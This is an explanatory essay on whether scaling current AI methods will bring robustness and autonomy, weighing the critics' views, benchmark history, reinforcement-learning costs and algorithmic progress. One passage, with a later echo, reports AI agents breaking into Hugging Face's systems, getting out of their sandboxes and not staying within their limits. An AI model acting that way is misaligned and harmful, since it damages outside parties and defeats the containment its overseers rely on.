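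A useful claim would also have to specify the test and what counts as the same recipe. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin doubt that tests designed for people measure anything comparable in machines. On IQ tests, for instance, models' scores don't correlate with one another as human scores do. This matters less for robustness and autonomy. If a company wants an agent to handle 99 out of 100 refund requests correctly, however customers phrase them, it can count the failures without deciding what mental faculty the agent has.

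Changes in the training recipe are a bigger difficulty, as the most specific forecast in the fine-tuning study shows. APPS is a set of hard programming problems on which all three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored close to zero. Snell and colleagues predicted that the family would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest version had 70 billion. The forecast is for a named ability and has a stated range, which is what the critics ask for. But to test it, someone would have to train a much larger LLaMA 2 on the same kind of data, and developers seldom keep their data the same for that long.

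### A jump could also come early

None of this supports a confident forecast that the jump is far away. A sceptic who says it won't come within the next order of magnitude is also predicting its timing, and from the same flat line. In the example above, the chance of success within 1.4 years is one in six.

Some of the evidence suggests that an ability could appear earlier than expected. In the experiments with seeds, a few runs succeeded at sizes where most failed, so a developer could get an ability early by chance. Fine-tuning made abilities appear in weaker models, so a developer who trains directly for an ability may not have to wait for larger models, though this would no longer be the kind of emergence the argument started with.

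Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects failed forecasts that a trend was about to level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would steady, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to the time horizons that METR, a research organisation, measures for AI models, and projected a slowdown. The next model released was above their curve. The post includes these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. It also gives one trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which has stood since ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have predicted that limit from how ramjets work. The post recommends understanding the process behind a trend wherever possible, but nobody yet understands the process behind emergent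 abilities well enough to predict when they will appear.

Without such understanding, people fall back on rules of thumb. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, which says that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Transformers are nine years old, so the next advance of that importance should be about nine years away, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which the blog dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. These odds are for new methods, not scaling, and they rest on very few past advances. Still, they make it hard to assume that even a breakthrough nobody has sketched yet is far off.

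The same rule can be applied to compute. If an ability has failed to appear over the last k tenfold increases, the rule gives a 1/(k + 1) chance that it appears in the next one. After five failures, that chance is one in six, the same as at the start of the ticket example. After a sixth failure, it falls to one in seven, or 14%, while the person with the tickets raises their estimate to 20%. After a seventh, the two estimates are 12.5% and 25%. Those two further failures would be almost no evidence of which of them had reasoned better, because the person with the tickets had given a 67% probability to both failures occurring, and the follower of Lindy's law had given 71%.

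## The case that new methods are needed

Some critics think current methods lack something that more compute cannot add, so waiting for the next jump in ability is pointless. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun blames the text that models learn from, Ilya Sutskever blames how poorly they generalise, and Rich Sutton blames imitation. Sara Hooker objects that a model stops learning once its developer releases it, and Gary Marcus wants learning combined with symbolic reasoning. Each diagnosis implies a prediction about robustness or autonomy, and some of these predictions have been much more accurate than others.

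### LeCun and the physical world

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said language models are "very limited" and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He argued that predicting the next word works well for fairly predictable sequences, such as code and mathematics, but that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict. For example, a network trained to predict every pixel from a camera on a moving car will use much of its capacity to predict the leaves on the trees instead of the cyclist ahead.

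His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. It compresses what it observes into an abstract description that omits details such as the leaves, then predicts the next description instead of the next image. An agent could use such a "world model" to compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that a robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had not seen before. But so far, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

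LeCun also compares the amounts of data that language models and children take in. Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports one version, in which a typical language model trains on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes, although the article rounds it to nearly 100. A small child has therefore taken in at least as much raw data as the model, and of a kind that text leaves out. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because most of what a child sees is almost identical to what the child saw a second earlier.

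If LeCun is right, systems trained mainly on text should be fragile in unfamiliar physical situations. They should also struggle with long jobs, because they can't foresee the results of their actions. The physical prediction has held up fairly well. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that does a job without training, while any teenager learns to drive in a few hours (IT之家, *AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*). Generalist AI's robots have narrowed that gap by doing some short tasks after one demonstration. Every current method has this gap, including LeCun's own, so it doesn't show that world models would close it.

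His claims about work on a computer have fared worse. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that a language model has a gigantic memory but does not invent new solutions. That is hard to reconcile with language models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, with nobody directing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that OpenAI had horribly designed the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He may be right about the sandboxes, but an agent that can carry out such an attack must be able to anticipate the results of its actions, at least in software. The agents still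 haven't shown full autonomy, since they didn't stay within their limits.

### Sutskever and the two students

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, divides recent AI history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Patel that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. His main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

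Sutskever gives the example of asking a model to fix a bug. It introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. Yet the same model does very well on hard programming tests. He compares it to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks with the published tests in mind. If training on those tasks doesn't improve much else, the model's scores will rise faster than its usefulness.

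Evolution might explain part of the human advantage. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager learning to drive starts with excellent vision. Sutskever says he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. But our distant ancestors didn't write software, so people's ability to learn mathematics and coding quickly and reliably suggests to Sutskever that the brain has a better learning method, and that researchers could find it. He says he has opinions about what it is but won't discuss them publicly, so others can't assess them.

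Sutskever and LeCun both have doubts about scaling, but they disagree about how much data children learn from. Sutskever thinks a 15-year-old has received a tiny fraction as much data as a model is trained on, yet understands it more deeply. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has already received more than the model. If the child's robustness comes from richer data, developers might reproduce it by training existing kinds of network on video and physical interaction. If it comes from a better way of learning, the extra data won't be enough.

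Sutskever also describes an obstacle to autonomy. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before anyone grades the result, and it learns nothing until then. The longer the job, the more compute the model uses before it learns anything. A value function, which estimates partway through whether things are going well, would let the model learn sooner. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. But Sutskever thinks, as the believers in scale do, that a value function would only save compute, and that training could eventually get the same results without one.

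It is too early to judge his prediction about the next hundredfold increase. He made it in November 2025, and at fivefold growth a year such an increase would take about 2.9 years, until late 2028. The gap between test scores and dependable work is easier to check now, and Rabanser and colleagues' finding that reliability had improved much less than capability supports him. He also has a commercial interest in being right. His company has raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, and will do better if ideas matter more than scale. LeCun and Hooker also run companies that depend on ideas mattering more than scale.

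### Learning from consequences, and after release

Sutton considers language models a dead end because they learn by imitation. A model trained on text learns what a person would probably write next. It doesn't find out what would happen if someone acted on those words, and it has no goal by which to judge the outcome. A panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) makes a related argument in its chapter on robots. An agent that only reads text or watches video tends to learn correlations, while one that acts can test its ideas about causes and revise them. The chapter adds that having a body is one way to get this ability, but not strictly the only way.

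On this view, an imitator should do worst on long jobs, where its own mistakes take it into situations nobody wrote about. Developers have largely conceded the point by adding reinforcement learning, which gives a model goals and shows it the results of its attempts. Sutskever had heard, from posts on Twitter, that some companies now spend more compute on this than on the first round of training. But these systems still start from imitation, and their progress suggests that it isn't a dead end. Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Transformer notes that the model behind Waymo's driverless cars has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, yet the cars may still drive in circles for no apparent reason.

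Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab before co-founding Adaption Labs, argues in *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (The Indian Express, 2026) that "just making the model bigger is done" and that scaling the transformer further won't bring worthwhile gains. She still expects good returns from reinforcement learning and inference compute. Her view conflicts with the strict reading of "without new methods" but is close to the middle one, except that she also wants models to keep learning after release. She says a company now ships the same model to billions of people, and those it doesn't suit have to perform "acrobatics" with their prompts. Putting a user's history into the prompt helps for a while but doesn't change the model.

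Hooker's diagnosis implies that a fixed model will remain sensitive to wording and local conditions, and that an agent will not get better at a job by doing it. The second prediction has held up well. In late 2025, Hassabis and Sutskever both said current systems lacked the ability to learn after release, and Hooker still called it an unsolved problem in February 2026. Her forecast that nobody would quadruple the size of their model within a year is harder to check, because the leading developers rarely publish sizes. She also says reinforcement learning needs far less compute than the first round of training, which conflicts with what Sutskever had heard. If he is right, the return to research will not make large data centres less useful.

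### Rules, variables and Marcus

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that deep learning by itself can make AI systems robust and autonomous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, puts him at the sceptical end of those who expect a paradigm change. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to variables. For example, the rule "copy x" works for any x, including one the system has never encountered.

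Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gives an example of what can go wrong without such rules. Suppose someone trains a simple, fully connected network to copy binary numbers but shows it only odd ones, which all end in 1. The network can get every training example right by always writing 1 at the end, and it will then copy every even number wrongly. A symbolic program can learn how to transform text from about five examples, as Microsoft Excel does when it completes a column. But Skalse acknowledges in the comments that this kind of learning takes too much computation on large problems.

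If Marcus is right, a model should fail when the structure of a problem stays the same but its contents change, which is a failure of robustness. Sarma and colleagues report that models do fail on unfamiliar problems and reason inconsistently over several steps, but that researchers dispute whether this is a fundamental limit. Developers have found a partial solution, which is to let models write and run programs. An agent that has to add up 10,000 invoices can write a short program that handles the last invoice exactly as it handled the first. Marcus could fairly call that a combination of learning and symbols, but Sarma and colleagues count the use of tools as part of the case that current approaches are sufficient.

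### Skalse's list, a few years on

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, by Skalse, dates from the first months of ChatGPT and collects ten arguments. Skalse doesn't claim that they refute the case for scale, and he thought AGI might be near or far. The view he argued against was fairly broad. When a reader objected that ChatGPT had already needed more than scale, he replied that it still counted as mostly a big transformer with comparatively minor additions.

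Several of the arguments are about how far success can be extrapolated. A ladder gets you higher in proportion to the material you use, but nobody will reach the moon by building a longer one. Decision trees, a simple classification method, can correctly label 45% of the pictures in a standard test, but they will never reach 99%. With unlimited text and storage, even a lookup table that memorised all its training text would eventually predict words as well as possible. So the case for scaling must show both that performance keeps improving with scale and that it will reach the required level with an amount of data and compute that somebody could obtain. Nothing since has weakened this argument, and it applies to robustness as much as to AGI.

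Skalse also points out that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were all more accurate than people at guessing the next word. This counts against Gwern's expectation that a model's remaining faults would disappear once it predicted text as well as people do. Gwern estimated bits per character, while Skalse was referring to correct guesses, so their measures differ. But a model can clearly beat people at one form of next-word prediction and still be much less competent than they are.

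Other arguments pointed to things that GPT-3 could not do, which makes the post the kind of dated list that can test claims about fundamental limits:

- GPT-3 played passable chess but could not solve a small maze described in words. Skalse took this as evidence that it had memorised many chess positions without learning to search. An agent that writes code can now solve such a maze with a short program. Hassabis's complaint about models' chess in December 2025 suggests that Skalse was right about the memorisation.
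- It could not reverse long words. A reader added that ChatGPT had failed to multiply 1,024 by 2,047. One line of code does either.
- Skalse doubted that a system trained to predict text could design computer viruses or run a company. Agents have since shown that they can at least break into one, although they had much more than text prediction in their training.
- Language models could not add to their long-term knowledge after training. If developers kept training them on new material, they tended to lose what they already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Skalse thought that the solution might be simple but would need an idea nobody had yet had. This weakness remains.

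Believers in scale can fairly count the first three among the limits that didn't last. Sceptics can reply that written reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning removed them, and that size alone might not have. The remaining weakness matters most for autonomy, because an agent on a three-month project has to remember in March what went wrong in January, and for now it depends on notes and whatever fits in its prompt.

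One reader objected more generally that most of Skalse's direct arguments would also prove that people aren't intelligent, since people forget things too, and a good chess player can't fold a protein after hearing the rules. Skalse replied that a human brain isn't a blank network trained by the same procedure, so it may find general rules that such a network would miss. This is reasonable, but it moves the argument from what networks can represent to what training will find, which no existing theory settles.

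### What researchers think, and what would change their minds

Sceptics often cite a survey that accompanied AAAI's March 2025 panel report, which 24 experienced researchers worked on (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). Of the 475 people surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Fortune (2025) gives the question in those words, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed it to large language models. Someone who expects world models or reinforcement learning to succeed might answer the two questions differently.

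Most of these researchers rejected the claim in early 2025, but the survey has several limits. van der Weij notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies, so the sample leans away from the people who train the largest models and those with the most money at stake. Respondents could skip topics, and only 31% answered the questions on robots, so the 76% may represent fewer than 475 people. The survey also didn't define how much a method could change and still be "current", and its questions were about AGI, a much higher bar than an agent that handles refunds dependably. The Decoder reports that the panel did identify weaknesses that bear on autonomy, including poor long-term planning and the lack of a memory for particular events.

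Sarma and colleagues also cite a larger survey, published in October 2025 but conducted in 2023, which asked researchers when they expected advanced AI but not which methods would produce it. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task before 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey held the year before. Such a large shift in one year is a reason to give little weight to experts' views on what is fundamentally impossible.

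Sarma and colleagues add a distinction between two questions that people tend to merge, whether scaling will keep bringing gains and whether those gains will be enough. (Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers directed, checked and revised the work.) LeCun doubts only that the gains will be enough, so another ten years of falling loss need not change his mind. People the report calls scaling maximalists expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think the field needs targeted improvements to the architecture expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later.

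The report proposes to settle the disagreement by watching training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for scale would be much stronger if the resulting models were robust on unfamiliar problems, causal questions and long multi-step tasks. Continued brittleness would instead favor new methods by a similar margin. This is a sensible test, but a developer who spends $10 billion will almost certainly change the training methods too, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of scale.

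### A new method might arrive soon

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he denies that this makes it distant. His odds come from Lindy's law. If the last comparable advance came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is

P = t / (t + T)

For the transformer, T is nine years, so the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. The answer depends heavily on what counts as comparable. Using the landmark dates that Astral Codex Ten lists, the formula gives:

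| An advance as large as | Date | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with extra inference compute | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years |

The multi-layer perceptron is an early network with several layers. LeCun wants to keep deep learning but replace the language model, so the transformer's row fits his position best. Marcus's position probably requires one of the lower two rows.

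The dates can also be used to test the rule. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron. Someone applying the rule in 1976, nine years into that gap, would have put even odds on an advance by 1985, 25 years before it actually came. In 2000, the rule would have given even odds of an advance by 2033, which was 23 years too late. In any gap, the rule is too optimistic for the first half and too pessimistic for the second. Over the whole gap, its even-odds forecasts come true exactly half the time and its 25% forecasts exactly a quarter of the time.

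The same would be true of popes' reigns or the gaps between volcanic eruptions, so the rule's good record on past dates is no evidence that it captures anything about AI. The rule gives the forecast someone should make if they have no idea whether the current gap is near its beginning or its end. It is still useful against anyone who assumes, without a reason, that a new paradigm must be decades away.

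Alexander thinks there are reasons to expect the next method sooner than the rule implies. The field has far more researchers than before, and AI systems may start to help them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, but the data centres will already be built when the next method arrives. If scaling stalls, he expects laboratories to try the proposals they already have until one works.

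Sutskever's account supports part of this. He recalls that AlexNet, the image network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Researchers can therefore show that an idea is good with little compute. But he also says that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and left more companies than ideas, which doesn't suggest that many proposals are waiting to be tested. Sarma and colleagues also report that some sceptics doubt current systems could make the creative leap to a better architecture. If the sceptics are right, AI assistance would not speed up the most important part of the research.

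Alexander's reply defends short timelines by giving up the claim that scale will be enough without new methods. A company waiting for a dependable agent also can't conclude from the reply that the next big advance will produce one, since the transformer was an important advance and did not.

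## Whether past gains came from scale or from new methods

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in compute for pre-training, the initial training on text, while methods stayed more or less the same. Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, pre-training compute has grown much more slowly, yet models have improved a great deal. People who credit scale and people who credit new methods both cite these later improvements as evidence.

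### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The closest thing to a test of the strict reading was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 and trained with about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as a disaster. OpenAI later quietly retired GPT-4.5.

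The scaling trend had held, however. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow compared eight versions of Meta's Llama 3, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods probably changed little and most of the difference between them came from compute. tmychow used their benchmark scores to estimate what ten times GPT-4's compute should achieve, and GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded that estimate. But Anthropic had achieved more at coding with a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

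GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI had usually increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, and the publication Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, although the exact figures are uncertain. GPT-5 still did better on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

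Epoch credits post-training for the gains. Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch roughly estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now costs $20 million to pre-train and still $2 million to post-train. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments.

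If Epoch is right, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run and a better method. A defender of the strict reading can still say that scale works, as GPT-4.5 showed, but not that scale alone produced GPT-5. However, Epoch counts only the final training run, and it estimates that OpenAI's spending on all R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI would by then have learned to apply the new techniques to larger models.

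### What reasoning models added

The new techniques produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers make them by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model on checkable tasks, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. This training improves the model's reasoning at any given length and teaches it to make good use of much longer reasoning.

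In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate these two effects. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes Anthropic built it from. He estimated how the reasoning model would have scored if it had written only as much as the earlier one, and attributed the rest of its advantage to the extra length.

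| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard math problems (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice math contest (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch had earlier attributed about half of the improvement to training and half to reasoning. They measured the effect of training by switching the model's reasoning off, but the model still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. Ord's correction for this extra output seems reasonable, though he studied only one company's models.

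Longer reasoning takes more inference compute, up to 30 times as much on the math problems, but the model could use it productively only because reinforcement learning had taught it how. The last column therefore doesn't isolate the share of the gains that came from scale. Similarly, a student who has learned to check her work will benefit from an extra hour in an exam, while one who hasn't may just hand in the paper early. The extra hour accounts for most of the first student's improvement, but it would not help every student as much.

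The middle reading is hard to apply to the past, because what counts as "today's post-training" changes every year. In March 2023, the term would have covered the training that made chatbots follow instructions. Large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was a new learning procedure introduced later, so a 2023 prediction that existing methods would be enough was wrong on this point. The same prediction made at the end of 2024 has been much more accurate, because developers have since improved their models largely by applying more of the new procedure.

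### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on finding out what more of it buys. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

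R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, about the value they found for their best recipe, the model has made 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase can add at most the remaining 1%.

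Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that forecasts are highly reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute, but more variable in coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do. It adds that most training runs stop long before the curve flattens, so a simpler rule fits them well, in which each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain.

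The height of the ceiling depended on the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues made the calculations in the model's last layer more precise, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. If their curve is right, no amount of compute would have lifted the less precise version above 52%. Some recipes that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. The best recipe combined existing techniques, as did the recipe for the 1,000-layer robot controllers, so it fits the middle reading as well as the loose one. But a laboratory that had chosen the wrong combination could not have made up the difference by adding compute.

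### What more reinforcement learning costs

In October 2025, Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that this kind of scaling would soon become too expensive. He used a pair of charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics contest, against the logarithm of compute:

1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%.
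2. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%, so the slope was only half as steep.
3. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in inference compute.
4. Other researchers estimate that each GPT generation's 100-fold increase in pre-training was worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Matching it with reinforcement learning would therefore take roughly a millionfold increase.

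Ord explains that developers could afford such poor returns because they had spent almost nothing on reinforcement learning at first. If it cost 1% as much as pre-training for o1, the tenfold increase for its successor o3 raised the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that the two costs were already equal for its model Grok 4 by July 2025.

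Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's data is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and he had to read the slopes from a handful of points. Methods have probably improved since then. In Khatri and colleagues' study, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common alternative, although the study used far less compute than OpenAI did.

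Epoch also disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive, since the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about five- to tenfold a year. One OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in April 2025, and another needed 5 million to do the same that December. Part of the saving comes from training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and Epoch acknowledges that models made this way seem more brittle. A company that wants a dependable agent might therefore not get the full saving. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adds that successive leading models have not become more expensive relative to paying people to do the same tasks.

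Epoch's reply weakens Ord's numbers more than his point about the low starting base. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* itself predicted that reasoning training, which had been growing tenfold every few months, would soon take up most of the available training compute and then grow only about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months and a millionfold increase takes ten years. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord later estimated that reinforcement learning could grow tenfold before it caught up with pre-training, and another tenfold after that. By his own exchange rate, that hundredfold increase would help about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. The rapid gains since 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the gains from the next few years of the same training, unless training methods keep improving.

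### How fast methods improve

Researchers often measure improvements in method by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives about elevenfold annual growth in effective compute, which the report rounds down to ten.

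Their figure for algorithms is close to a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied hundreds of language models and found that efficiency had improved about 2.8-fold a year. Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch, puts scores from many benchmarks on one capability scale, and Genewein and colleagues take a figure of about sixfold a year from this work. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that the compute needed to catch up to a level some model has already reached falls 16- to 60-fold a year.

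Genewein and colleagues' other two factors come to 3.75-fold a year. Holding those fixed, the share of the growth in effective compute that comes from better algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale, would be:

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 45% |
| 6-fold | 58% |
| 16-fold | 68% |
| 60-fold | 76% |

So the answer to whether scale or method contributed more depends on which estimate one believes.

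Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A developer that is catching up can train on the leading model's outputs, which the leader could not do, so the catch-up figures probably overstate progress at the frontier. Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train for similar tests. The samples are small too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a fivefold annual reduction in compute for one band of capability from 12 models. With compute held fixed, its estimates of capability growth run from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4. It warns that carelessly extrapolating from a fivefold difference between models released a month apart could give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

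### When the value of a method depends on scale

All these estimates treat scale and method as separate factors that multiply together. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing some of the past decade's improvements from a small transformer. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they judged that adding the others in the literature would still leave the total below a hundredfold.

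They looked for the missing gains at larger sizes. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. At a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while the smaller improvements developers made to transformers since 2017 helped by about the same factor at every size.

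Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023. They estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text accounted for a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. How much each one improves efficiency depends on how much compute a developer uses.

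Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a very long way, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. A small error in their estimate of how fast LSTMs improve would change the result a lot, and they ran no experiments on training data. Genewein and colleagues credit past gains to many small changes that add up, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested the small changes directly, the combined gain was about 8-fold, while the separate effects would suggest 22-fold.

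If the result is even roughly right, nobody can neatly divide past progress between scale and method. A developer in 2017 who adopted the transformer but kept to tiny models would have gained little, and so would one who kept the LSTM and bought more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that share an efficient design, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, which amounts to no algorithmic progress over the series.

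### From 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% in September, which the foundation calls "a noticeable step-function change".

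This looks like the kind of jump that the argument from emergence predicts. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used to train leading models would have only a little more than doubled in those six months. If Astra had followed that trend with unchanged training methods, doubling the compute would have taken models from almost complete failure to solving most of the test. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Astra, and *GPT-6 Astra* credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". More pre-training compute might account for most of the improvement or hardly any of it.

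The effect of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game, is easier to measure. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra with both, at six settings for how much it reasons:

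| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

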